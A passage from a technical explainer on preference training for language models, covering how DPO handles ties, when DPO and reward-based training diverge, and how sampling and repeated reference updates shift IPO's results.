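After training only on clear pairs, the DPO model made extremely confident predictions about translations of nearly equal quality. A gap of 13 means the model predicts that fewer than one person in 400,000 would choose the other translation. The average gap is near zero only because large positive and large negative gaps were about equally common.

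Adding ties to ordinary DPO kept the language model closer to its reference but made its translations and summaries worse. Either variant also kept the model closer, and the model performed about as well as one trained with DPO on clear pairs alone. This is good evidence that discarding ties contributes to inflated gaps. But including ties doesn't put an upper limit on the gap for a pair that never ties and always has the same winner. In the Rao–Kupper variant, the probability that the better response wins outright is σ(gap − 1.10), which keeps rising with the gap, so the gap for such a pair would still be infinite if nothing else restrained it. Tied pairs restrain it through the weights they share with clear pairs.

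### When DPO and reward-based training part ways

The proof that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimum assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example where it can't. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first because it beats the third, and this lowers the second, which is the best response. Starting from equal probabilities at τ = 10, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. More data would not prevent this, and it can happen even when no pair's comparisons are unanimous.

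Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that either direct or two-stage training can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the language model is less able to represent the truth. They also construct a case where only a few features affect the reward and two-stage training needs far fewer comparisons than direct training.

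*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the two methods agree only if the reference model doesn't favour the losing response too strongly, but the proof of equivalence by Azar and colleagues has no such condition. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the optimal model favours the response people chose, under either method. Suppose the reference model gives B 20 times as often as A, although people choose A 90 per cent of the time. At τ = 1, the optimal model multiplies A's odds by 9, which still leaves B ahead, 69 per cent to 31. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage training would also leave B ahead, as the correct balance between reward and penalty.

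They also warn that DPO can stall while B is still more likely than A, because its push towards A weakens as A's odds rise above their value under the reference model. The size of this effect depends on the starting odds. At τ = 0.1, a model that starts with odds of 20 to 1 against A still has 43 per cent of the maximum push when A becomes as likely as B. If the log odds start at −50, as they might for long responses, less than 1 per cent is left at that point. For a unanimous pair, DPO's optimum gives the loser zero probability, but a finite training run may still leave the loser more likely than the winner.

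### How sampling changes IPO's answer

IPO's win rates depend on which responses the data contain, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99 per cent of the time. Equal sampling gives A a win rate of 51 per cent and B a win rate of 66 per cent, so IPO favours B although A beats every rival. The paper proves that no fixed way of sampling avoids such errors for every set of preferences. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO always ranks the responses correctly, but the size of the shifts still depends on sampling.

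The effect is easy to see when preferences are unanimous. Suppose A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. By the win-rate formula, the shift between two neighbours is half their combined share of the sampled responses, divided by τ. At τ = 1:

| Share of samples: A, B, C | Shift, A against B | Shift, B against C |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.45 | 0.28 |
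| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. In the last row, B appears to beat C almost ten times as strongly as A beats B, but only because the data contain so many copies of C.

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest language model to write the next set of responses and sometimes also as the next reference. Updating the reference undoes IPO's bound. With two responses and a unanimous winner, every round adds 1/(2τ) to the winner's log odds. If the responses start out equally likely and τ = 1, the winner's probability is 62 per cent after one round and 99.3 per cent after ten, and it approaches 100 per cent with further rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that the same collapse onto one response occurs with many responses if preferences are consistent enough. If preferences form a cycle, the probabilities can also cycle instead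 of settling.

The simulation ran for 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt, using 4,924 consistent sets of preferences and 118 with cycles. Collapse and oscillation got worse when the reference model was refreshed more fully, the penalty was weaker, or training relied more on the latest model's own responses. The simulation updated tables of probabilities rather than training language models, so it leaves out the shared weights that complicate real training. Keeping the original reference model in every round would at least stop the shifts from adding up.
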